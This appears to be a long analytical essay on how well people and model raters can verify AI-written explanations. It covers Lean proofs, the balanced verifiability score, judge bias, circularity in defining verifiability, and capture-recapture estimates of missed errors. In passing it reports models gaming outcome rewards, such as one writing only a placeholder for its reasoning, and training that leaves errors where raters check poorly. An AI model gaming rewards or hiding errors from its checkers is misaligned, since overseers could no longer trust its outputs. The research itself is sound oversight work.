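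A proof checked in Lean is the limiting case of the earlier arithmetic. If Lean's kernel never accepts an invalid step, *p* is 1 and so is *p*<sup>*n*</sup> for a proof of any length. Depth then doesn't affect how much a reader can trust the last step.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 maths problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

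Lean's kernel rejects a proof that has a wrong sign in the middle of a calculation. If a paper with complete Lean code still had a sign error, the error would have to be in the prose or in the formal statement of the theorem. In the second case, the Lean code would correctly prove a different theorem from the one the paper announced.

People therefore still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. They also have to check for extra assumptions, because an author can tell Lean to take a claim for granted. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, which makes this fairly quick. Checking the definitions is harder. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero to give zero, so Lean accepts this proof:

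```lean
example (volume : ℚ) : volume / 0 = 0 := div_zero volume
```

Suppose someone defines the number of days that the Harwick reservoir will last as `volume / draw`. Lean treats division by zero as zero, so it can prove that a town that draws no water will run out immediately. Every step of the proof is valid, so only a reader who knows what the definition is supposed to mean will notice the problem. Definitions in advanced mathematics often build on dozens of others, so a reader who wants to be sure what a theorem means may still have to check a long chain of definitions.

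## Whether an explanation helps a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one

Models usually explain their answers in prose, which Lean's kernel can't check, so a reader has to decide whether to believe the explanation. An experimenter can test whether an explanation helps by collecting verdicts on the same answer with and without it. Zhu and colleagues based a score on this comparison and used it to test whether more accurate models also write explanations that make their mistakes easier to catch.

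### Four cells with equal weight

The score sorts answers into four cells, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the rater's first verdict, on the answer alone, was right. The rater then judges the answer again with its explanation. The last two columns give the share of right second verdicts for two raters who learn nothing from the explanation:

| Answer | First verdict | Right second verdict | Accepts anything with an explanation | Ignores the explanation and repeats the first verdict |
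|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Reject | Reject | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Reject | Accept | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Accept | Accept | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>4</sub> are the shares in the four rows, the balanced verifiability score is

*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + *v*<sub>3</sub> + *v*<sub>4</sub>).

Suppose an explanation leads a rater to correct half of their mistaken first verdicts and abandon 10% of their correct ones, both when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The score is (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9)/4 = 0.7.

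### What 19 students can show

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as raters. They compared these models with the 19 students from the first section to check that the models are a fair substitute for people. The 40 maths answers included ten from each cell, based on a model's quick verdicts. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight others with them. Students had up to four minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

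The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them. This difference of 2.7 points is too small to show that explanations hurt, because with only about 144 verdicts in each condition, its standard error is about 4.5 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 6. The students had also passed a test on judging such solutions, so they may have needed explanations less than most readers would.

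Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between students and models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa between a student and a model was 0.50 for answers with explanations, and 0.48 for answers alone if the model could reason before giving a verdict. If the student and the model each accept half of the answers, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of answers.

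This agreement is weaker support for using models as raters than it seems, because two raters who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. With explanations, the students were right 80.9% of the time and the models 84.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.809 × 0.848 + 0.191 × 0.152 = 71.5% of answers, for a kappa of 0.43. The same calculation for answers alone gives 0.47, almost exactly the observed figure. The study therefore gives little evidence that the same explanations mislead both models and people, which is what matters most if models are to replace people as raters.

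Two other experiments with people found that explanations did little to help them catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a model's advice more useful when the model explained its verdict, but explanations did not significantly change how often they relied on wrong advice.

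### Scores across post-training

Developers usually train a model in stages. They first pretrain it to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example responses, and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), on pairs of responses labelled with the better one. Zhu and colleagues scored two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, after each stage. These are Tulu's results on GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems:

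| Stage | Accuracy | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Right, first rejected | Right, first accepted | *v*<sub>bal</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 32.4% | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 | 0.737 |
| After SFT | 65.9% | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.854 |
| After DPO | 82.2% | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 | 0.823 |
| Final | 88.2% | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 | 0.839 |

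Zhu and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose while the score stagnated. This fairly describes the stages after SFT, but not the whole process. Between the pretrained and final versions of both models, the score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 on all four benchmarks. The gains came mainly from right answers, which raters had often rejected when the pretrained version explained them.

More worryingly, raters' performance on wrong answers fell between SFT and DPO in 14 of the 16 cells (two for each model on each benchmark). One of the largest falls, from 0.717 to 0.602, was for wrong answers that raters had first accepted. The overall score fell only on GSM8K, because on the other benchmarks gains on right answers made up for these losses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent and so removes signs that could have alerted a rater.

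Another possibility is that training fixed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. Tulu's share of wrong answers on GSM8K fell from 34.1% to 17.8% between SFT and DPO. Suppose the number of wrong answers that raters first accepted fell in the same proportion, and the explanations of the remaining ones didn't change. The whole drop from 0.717 to 0.602 would follow if raters had caught 84% of the errors that training removed, since

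(17.8 × 0.602 + 16.3 × 0.84) / 34.1 ≈ 0.717.

Limiting the comparison to questions the model got wrong at both stages, as Wen and colleagues did, would show whether the explanations themselves had become more misleading.

The scores also vary by more than some of the changes they are meant to measure. The final Tulu model's GSM8K score is 0.839, 0.788 or 0.757 in different parts of the paper, while the overall fall after DPO was 0.031.

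When Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3 got 98% right but scored only 0.516. Half of that score depends on the 2% it got wrong. There are exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90% of the same problems right and had the highest score (0.833).

### Better judgement or readier acceptance

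Raters who accept more wrong answers may be worse at telling right from wrong, or they may just have become more willing to accept any answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated these possibilities by changing the explanations while keeping the answers fixed. They asked 14 models to judge 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about images.

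On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a short, plausible one. But they also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. If *H* is the share of wrong answers that a rater rejects and *F* the share of right answers, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = ½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means the rater is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower *c* means the rater accepts more readily. With the average rates, *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.84 while *d′* goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Across the 14 models, the change in *c* was clear, but the change in *d′* was too small to distinguish from zero.

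Generic filler text didn't have this effect, so the models were responding to the content of the explanations. Explanations written to be persuasive were no more effective than plain ones. The results differed between raters. GPT-5.6 Luna was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it had an explanation, rejecting more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, also found large differences between raters. In one test, models judged a small model's answers to factual questions, only 23.2% of which were right. The rates below follow from the paper's figures, with the balanced score from the first section, which ignores the first verdict:

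| Rater | Detection rate, without and with reasoning | False alarm rate | Verdicts correct | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 58% → 33% | 67% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 63% → 76% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 76% → 84% | 81% → 74% |

The reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept nearly every answer. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject answers much more often, which raised its accuracy because most of the answers were wrong. However, its balanced score fell because it also began to reject almost half of the right answers. The effect of an explanation on verifiability therefore depends on the rater.

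### Restyling and outside information

Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve explanations without changing the answers. They had a model rewrite the explanations as numbered steps, in a more professional style, or in a shorter and simpler form. On GSM8K, each style lowered the score for all three models tested, by 0.015 to 0.080. Raters became worse at rejecting wrong answers they had first accepted. On the other benchmarks, the effects were small and mixed. The raters were models, so the result doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that interactive layouts helped students.

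Two methods that added information worked better:

| Method | What it adds | Change in *v*<sub>bal</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase | A comparison with other responses to the same question, with disagreements pointed out | +0.024 to +0.083 on maths, −0.069 to +0.036 on factual questions |
| Oracle-rephrase | A stronger model's verdict on each claim, as a note in the text | +0.026 to +0.086 on factual questions |

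Comparing responses works well for maths, because a faulty calculation often gives a different result from the other attempts. It is less useful for facts, because several responses may repeat the same false claim, and a disagreement doesn't show which claim is true. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim separately.

The oracle method's success is unsurprising because the new text contains notes such as "this claim could not be verified", which a rater can follow without understanding the explanation any better. This shows that raters use a fact-checker's findings when they have them. The method's practical value depends on how often the fact-checker is right.

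### Two other measures of reasoning

Two other papers from 2026 also use a model as the reader, but they test whether the reader can follow the reasoning to an answer, not whether the answer is right.

In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) give a second model the question and the first model's reasoning. They define verifiability as the percentage of questions on which the second model reaches the same answer as the first, even if that answer is wrong. They tested reasoning from four models, using ten small models in the second role. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than Phi-4 Reasoning (94% vs. 81%) but had lower verifiability (80% vs. 88%).

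Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that verifiability doesn't correlate with accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.20, but with four models there are only six pairs to compare, so reversing one pair changes a correlation by 0.33. The verifiability score also depends heavily on the reader. For Gemma 3's reasoning about common-sense questions, it was 61% with the five stronger readers and 22% with the five weaker ones.

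In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure whether reasoning is sufficient to reach an answer without the question. They remove the final answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. They call this a permissive test, because reasoning can pass even if it leaves out necessary steps.

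Researchers used the test to study reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. Sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 puzzle and maths tasks for a 3-billion-parameter model, although accuracy generally improved. On one task about transforming grids of numbers, the model improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. One small model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

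On hard competition maths, however, sufficiency rose from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Rewarding sufficiency as well as correctness produced clearer reasoning with about the same accuracy. A model could get the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues tried a stricter test that removes restatements of the question, and still found an improvement.

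| Measure | What the reader receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Question, explanation and answer | Judging correctly whether the answer is right |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Question and reasoning | Reaching the writer's answer |
| Yu and colleagues | Reasoning without its answer, with and without the question | Reaching the same answer both times |

Suppose a model calculates that the Harwick reservoir will last 131 days by dividing 4.6 million by 35,000, but the correct volume is 4.2 million. A reader who follows the division also gets 131, so the reasoning passes the second and third tests. Under Zhu and colleagues' measure, the rater succeeds only by rejecting the answer, and the clear but false calculation may make that harder. The two reasoning measures help find vague or incomplete explanations, but they don't measure whether readers catch errors.

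### When models stand in for people

A model rater may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the same provider. People also make mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones. If a writer and a model rater both believe a common myth, the measured score will be low even if most people would spot the error. The score will be too high for a reader who doesn't know an obscure fact that the writer and rater both know.

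Zhu and colleagues averaged raters from three providers, which helps less than one might expect. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers make about as many of the same errors as judges from one provider. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much independent information a panel provides. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number of judges is

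*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Three raters whose errors were equally correlated would count as about 1.7.

Agreement between models doesn't show that they judge as people would. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that tests model judges in several languages, the five best judges had a kappa of 0.46 with one another but only 0.28 with people. Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between sufficiency scores from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. This shows the scores are repeatable, but both models come from OpenAI, and neither result measures how well a person could follow the reasoning.

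### The first verdict decides the cell

A score of 0.5 means the explanation gave no help only if a rater who ignores it gives the same verdict twice. If the rater instead has an 84% chance of being right each time, whatever the first verdict was, they will be right 84% of the time in every cell and score 0.84 without using the explanation.

A *v*<sub>bal</sub> score around 0.8 doesn't show that an explanation helped. In the student data, a model's quick verdicts determined the cells, and each cell had ten answers, so the students' accuracy is close to a *v*<sub>bal</sub> score. By that measure, they would get about 0.81 with explanations and 0.84 without.

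In the main experiments, the model raters wrote out their reasoning before the first verdict but gave the second one immediately. The two verdicts therefore differed in more than the presence of an explanation. A better control would be to collect another verdict on the answer alone, under the same conditions as the verdict with the explanation. The explanation's contribution would then be

*v*<sub>bal</sub> with the explanation − *v*<sub>bal</sub> from a second look without it.

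The restyling experiments partly avoid the problem because they compare explanations of the same answers, so any benefit from a second look should affect both versions about equally.

### One score for the whole explanation

The raters in Zhu and colleagues' experiments judged only whether the final answer was right, so they could get full credit without noticing a wrong step in the explanation.

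Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, show how large this gap can be for models. They changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct maths solutions and left the final answer alone. They then asked three models to assess the reasoning:

| Judge | Accepted the original solution | Accepted the solution with a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
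| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | 90% | 92% |

These judges were supposed to check the reasoning, but they accepted the altered solutions about as often as the originals. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected far more solutions when the final answer was wrong, but rejected fewer when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. Both seem to have relied mainly on whether the final answer was right and matched the reasoning.

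To apply the balanced verifiability score to one part of an output, an experimenter would have to treat that part as the answer. For the Harwick calculation, one group of raters would judge "the water will last 120 days" with and without the written-out division, and a second group would do the same for a version with a planted error. The experimenter would repeat this for each part, because an explanation that helps raters catch a mistake in the division may not help them catch a wrong volume.

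## Is it circular to define verifiability by the errors raters missed?

If a researcher calls a part of an output "hard to verify" because raters missed the error in it, then the finding that the errors raters missed were in hard-to-verify parts is true by definition, and would be true even if the raters had guessed at random.

According to the first section's guess, training on human approval removes errors from the parts that raters check well and leaves errors in the parts they check badly. If "check badly" only means that raters accepted the remaining errors, no experiment could refute this guess.

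### Two hundred errors and two raters

If a set of outputs contains 200 errors and any rater has a 50% chance of catching each one, all the errors are equally hard to catch. Rater A catches 100 of them on average. If the researcher then labels the parts where A missed an error "hard" and the rest "easy", A's detection rate is 0% on the hard parts and 100% on the easy ones, but this difference is entirely due to luck.

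Now rater B reads the same outputs without seeing A's verdicts. B catches about 50 of the errors that A missed and 50 of those that A caught, so A's label doesn't help predict which errors B will catch.

Next, suppose the errors really do differ. Any rater has an 80% chance of catching each of 100 easy errors and a 20% chance of catching each of 100 hard ones. A again catches 100 errors on average, but B's results change:

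| A's verdict | Easy errors | Hard errors | B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 20 | 80 | 16 + 16 = 32% |
| Caught | 80 | 20 | 64 + 4 = 68% |

A's results look the same in both cases, so only B's results can show whether the label means anything. The 36-point gap can't come from the definition, because B's verdicts weren't used in the labelling. It is also too large to be luck, since a difference between two groups of 100 errors has a standard error of about seven points.

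If the total number of errors is known, the overlap between the raters also shows how much the errors differ. Both raters caught 68 of the 200 errors, or 34%. If all the errors were equally hard, both would have caught 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. For two raters with the same chances of success,

variance of the detection probability = share that both catch − (share that each catches)².

The variance here is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. This is correct because 0.8 and 0.2 are each 0.3 away from their average of 0.5.

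One rater's verdict is still a crude label, since 20 of the 100 errors A missed were easy. Suppose instead that five raters label the errors, and an error counts as hard if at most two of them catch it. A sixth rater would then catch about 23% of the "hard" errors and 77% of the "easy" ones.

Some existing datasets have enough raters for this kind of test. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, used one in which 30 people judged each of 120 short, model-written hotel advertisements. After they removed people who failed an attention check, 19 to 22 verdicts remained for each advertisement. They used the share of people who reported an invented claim instead of combining the verdicts into a single one. With that many verdicts, a researcher could use half of the raters to identify which advertisements are hard and test the result on the other half.

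### Degrees of circularity

Pointing out a circle doesn't settle whether it does any harm. *Circularity*, a chapter on inductive reasoning, argues that some circles are benign, and that others merely serve as the basis of a convention. How much harm the circle does here depends on who labels the parts and who tests the label:

| What makes a part "hard to verify" | How the researcher tests the label | What "missed errors lie in hard parts" then means |
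|---|---|---|
| Raters missed the error in it | Same raters, same errors | Nothing, because it is true by definition |
| Raters missed the error in it | Held-out raters, same errors | Raters of this kind tend to miss the same errors |
| It has a feature chosen in advance, such as having no citation | New raters, new errors | The feature predicts where raters will miss errors |

Held-out raters are people like B, whose verdicts did not help decide which parts count as hard. Their results apply only to raters of the same kind. If neither A nor B knows a certain Python library, both will miss a bug that a regular user of the library would notice at once.

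Two raters can also miss the same errors for reasons unrelated to the parts. If both read from the top and run out of time, both will miss the errors near the end. Showing the parts to each rater in a different random order would prevent this, if the parts make sense out of order.

A prediction based on a feature chosen in advance can be wrong, unlike a definition. In the experiment by Esposito and colleagues, developers noticed problems more often in complex code, though one might have expected the opposite. A feature can also help predict which errors raters would miss in outputs that nobody has read yet. Suppose 90% of hard errors are in uncited claims and 90% of easy errors are in cited ones. Raters would then catch 26% of the errors in uncited claims and 74% of those in cited claims.

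Researchers have to choose the feature before they look at the results, or test it on new errors. In an experiment on code, Scalabrino tested 121 possible predictors of understanding. About six would pass the usual 5% significance threshold even if none actually predicted understanding.

### When the raters are the right standard

When the question is what training will reward, it is appropriate for a measure of verifiability to depend on who the raters are. If a developer trains a model on the verdicts of certain contractors, an error those contractors accept earns as much reward as a correct statement, even if a specialist would spot it in seconds.

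Suppose that 10% of contractors and 90% of water engineers would catch a wrong figure for the Harwick reservoir. We would use the 10% to predict whether training will discourage the error, and the 90% to predict whether the water board will notice it before acting on the answer. The figure has no single "real" verifiability, since the first section defined verifiability for a given kind of rater.

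This justifies the choice of raters, but it doesn't justify using the same verdicts twice. The contractors' acceptance of a certain error doesn't establish that they would accept similar ones. Testing that prediction requires new errors or held-out contractors from the same pool.

Held-out contractors are also useful if the original verdicts were used to train the reward model. Suppose rater A overlooks an error by chance, and the reward model learns from that verdict to favour similar outputs. Errors like the one A missed may become more common after training, even if they are no harder to catch than others. A researcher who used A's verdicts to decide which parts are hard to verify would wrongly conclude that training had shifted errors into those parts.

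### Defining a quantity by how one measures it

Physicists and psychologists have argued about this kind of circularity for a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how the physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the existing gauges failed at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them, which led him to think about what a quantity means when nobody has a way to measure it. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view now known as operationalism.

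According to operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are two different concepts. Detection rates and checking times would likewise measure two different kinds of verifiability, even if researchers used the same word for both.

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that on the most extreme version of this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a method of measurement is valid, because a method that defines the concept can't be wrong. His point is the general form of the circularity objection. Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

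Raters judged the uncited sentence about evaporation quickly but little better than chance. If checking time defined verifiability, that sentence would be easy to verify. People can reasonably object to that conclusion only because they mean more by "easy to verify" than "quick to judge".

Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for the results of two methods if the results agreed wherever both methods worked. Researchers who want to use checking time as a proxy for detection rates should likewise first measure both on the same parts to see whether they agree.

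Psychologists faced a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, for which no perfect test exists. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses whether the way a patient copies a figure made of dots can reveal "compulsive rigidity". The test can be compared with a psychiatrist's opinion, but that opinion may be no more accurate than the test. In the paper's example, the psychiatrist rates a relaxed patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. If several tests and the psychiatrist tend to agree, it is sensible to conclude that they all partly reflect the same trait, not that one of them defines it.

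Cronbach and Meehl recommend working out what a measure should and shouldn't correlate with. Suppose students who score higher on a test also have sweatier palms when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the score also correlates with other signs of tension but not with career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

The same approach works for local verifiability. If a score measures how well raters can check a part, held-out raters should miss more errors in parts with low scores. Giving raters the annual report should help them check the reservoir's volume but not the judgement about the hosepipe ban. The score should also predict missed errors among parts of the same length. Any of these predictions could be wrong, so they test the score in a way that a definition can't.

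A measure can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of Binet's intelligence test, which psychologists first valued because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions. Later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the test and ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement. Similarly, a researcher could look for features shared by the errors that one group of raters missed. If those features predict new raters' mistakes better than the first group's verdicts do, the researcher should rely on the features.

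### How scientists learned to trust thermometers

The philosopher Hasok Chang studied how scientists came to trust thermometers before they had a correct one to compare them with. To read a temperature from the height of a liquid, you have to know how the liquid expands with temperature, but finding that out already requires a way to measure temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Chang's book of that name, shows that thermometers that agreed at 0°C and 100°C could differ widely in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol one read 44°C and a water one read 26°C.

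In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. For a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, on a scale running from 0 for melting ice to 80 for boiling water, mercury came closest:

| Liquid | Reading |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 |
| Water | 19.2 |

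But the calculation assumed that heating water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton disputed this, and nobody could test the assumption without a reliable thermometer. Experiments with planted errors similarly assume that a planted error is about as hard to catch as a natural one in the same place.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest standard, which Chang calls comparability. He required thermometers of the same type to agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3°C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its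 rivals, but not that it was correct. Thermometers filled with another gas differed from air thermometers by up to 3°C.

Researchers can apply Regnault's test to raters by randomly dividing them into two groups and checking whether both groups find the same parts hard. If the groups disagree, the results depend too much on who was in each group. If they agree, the measure is consistent, but all the raters may share a weakness, such as trusting any claim that contains a precise number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* raises the same problem for physical measurements, where instruments can agree because they share a bias.

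One way to deal with this is to check an instrument against one that works differently. The encyclopedia describes an experiment that uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when they get hotter. The thermometer itself relies on mercury expanding, so scientists can avoid circularity by first checking it against a thermometer that holds a gas at constant volume, which doesn't depend on the law they are testing.

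According to Chang, scientists improved the concept of temperature and its measurement together. They began with a rough sense of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and then used the instruments to correct it. Verifiability research has barely begun this process. It has no equivalent of the air thermometer but has several methods that can fail in different ways.

### Planted errors

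Having an experimenter plant the errors removes part of the circularity, because the set of errors then doesn't depend on what raters catch. The main drawback is that planted errors, such as the bugs contractors inserted for McAleese and colleagues, may be unlike the errors models make on their own.

Planting errors can also make the reasoning circular if the researcher's expectations influence the errors. A researcher who expects uncited claims to be hard to check might unintentionally plant subtler errors in them. Raters would then miss more errors in uncited claims only because those errors were subtler. To avoid this, the researcher could apply a fixed rule to every part, such as changing each number by 10%, or ask someone who doesn't know the hypothesis to write the errors.

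The person who planted an error also shouldn't judge how well others describe it. In the experiment by McAleese and colleagues, contractors inserted bugs and compared their own descriptions of them with critiques by models. They typically rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did.

### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Natural errors don't have this drawback, but nobody knows how many there are. Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch more and see how many are marked. If few are marked, the lake must contain many fish. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) points out that the method works for any search by two or more people for a finite number of items. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions its use for counting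 faults in large programs.

If A finds *n*<sub>A</sub> errors, B finds *n*<sub>B</sub> and both find *m* of the same ones, the simplest estimate is

total = *n*<sub>A</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> / *m*.

The reasoning is that B found *m* of A's *n*<sub>A</sub> errors, so B probably found the same share of all the errors. This is true only if the errors that A found are no easier for B than the rest. In the earlier example, it works when all 200 errors are equally hard and fails when they differ:

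| | Equally hard errors | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each rater | 100 | 100 |
| Found by both | 50 | 68 |
| Found by at least one | 150 | 132 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 147 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 50 | 15 |
| Actual number that both missed | 50 | 68 |

In the second case, the estimate suggests that only 15 errors remain, but there are actually 68. The method fails exactly when some parts are harder to check than others, which is the situation verifiability research is about. More generally, if both raters have the same chance of finding any given error, the estimate is the true total divided by 1 + *v*/*p*², where *p* is the average detection probability and *v* is its variance across errors. Here that is 200 / (1 + 0.09/0.25) = 147.

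Two raters alone can't reveal the problem. If there were 147 errors and each rater had a 68% chance of catching any of them, each rater would also find 100, and 68 of those would be found by both.

The estimate can also be too high if the raters are good at finding different kinds of errors. Suppose A catches 80% of the factual errors and 20% of the coding errors, and B does the reverse. With 100 errors of each kind, only 32 errors would be caught by both raters, and the estimate would be 313 instead of 200. Webster and Kemp also show that widely used versions of the formula often give estimates that are too low, even when all the items are equally easy to find.

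More raters help, because errors that only one of them finds suggest that others remain hidden. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) uses a method of this kind, borrowed from ecologists who estimate the number of species in an area, to work out how many errors crowdworkers have left in a dataset. A simple formula by the statistician Anne Chao shows how such methods work. With *k* raters, let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the number of errors that exactly one rater found and *f*<sub>2</sub> the number that exactly two found. Then

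total = number found + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *f*<sub>1</sub>² / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>).

With the mixture of easy and hard errors, five raters would find 167 errors between them. About 42 of these would be found by exactly one rater and about 26 by exactly two. The estimate is 167 + 0.8 × 42²/52 = 194, much closer to 200 than the estimate of 147 from two raters.

The estimate leaves out errors that no rater could find, however many raters there are. If the outputs contained another 50 such errors, it would still be 194. It also leaves out errors that nobody reaches. If A and B both run out of time after the first 100 of 200 equally hard errors, and each finds 50, with 25 in common, the estimate is 100. *A Data Quality Metric* notes that it is often unrealistic to expect every worker to go through every record.

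The formula also relies on every reported error being real. If each rater in the equally hard case also reports 30 imaginary errors, all different, each list has 130 entries, the overlap is still 50, and the estimate rises from 200 to 338. Researchers would have to remove the false alarms before using the formula, and to do that they would need independent ground truth about each report.

### Do annotators agree on where the errors are?

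To count an overlap, researchers must also decide when two raters have found the same error, which is harder than recognizing a tagged fish. In span annotation, people mark the exact words that contain an error and label its type. Two studies from 2025 show how much annotators disagree.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models write short texts, such as weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, from data tables. Seven of the researchers marked the errors in the same 12 texts. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 if two people mark exactly the same words with the same error types, and 0 if they have no such marks in common. If two people each mark ten passages of equal length and agree completely on four and not at all on the rest, the score is 0.4. The researchers averaged 0.444, although they had written the guidelines.

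They then recruited crowdworkers and tested them on five of these texts, requiring a score above 0.5. Only 50 of the 230 people passed. This was stricter than the researchers' own average agreement, although the five texts may have been easier than the others. Kasner and colleagues later rechecked 108 of the crowdworkers' annotations:

| Verdict on the annotation | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
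| Partially correct | 4 |
| Real problem, wrong type | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

About 45% were fully correct, but 65% pointed to at least some real problem, which is the more relevant figure for finding errors. Only one person rechecked each annotation, so some of these verdicts may be wrong too.

Schmidtová and colleagues found even less agreement. They had 124 crowdworkers compare hotel advertisements with the descriptions they were based on, and two people checked each of the 496 pairs. Agreement between the two groups of annotators was between 0.11 and 0.20 when the type of error had to match, and between 0.28 and 0.34 when any overlap counted. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks. One check was an advertisement that said a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River.

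These differences would make capture-recapture estimates almost meaningless. For the longer descriptions, one group marked 176 errors and the other 154. If any overlap counts as a match, the scores imply about 56 shared errors, which gives an estimated total of about 480. If the type must match as well, they imply about 33 shared errors and a total of about 830. Both estimates are also likely to be much too high, because experts who rechecked 60 annotations from the study found that 32 marked text with no error.

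Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that raters marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the hotel's description, especially when the description was long. If so, the difficulty of checking led to false alarms instead of missed errors. A definition based only on missed errors would wrongly classify these statements as easy to check, because raters who flag them whether or not they are true will catch most of the false ones. The balanced score from the first section avoids this mistake.

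### Independent ground truth

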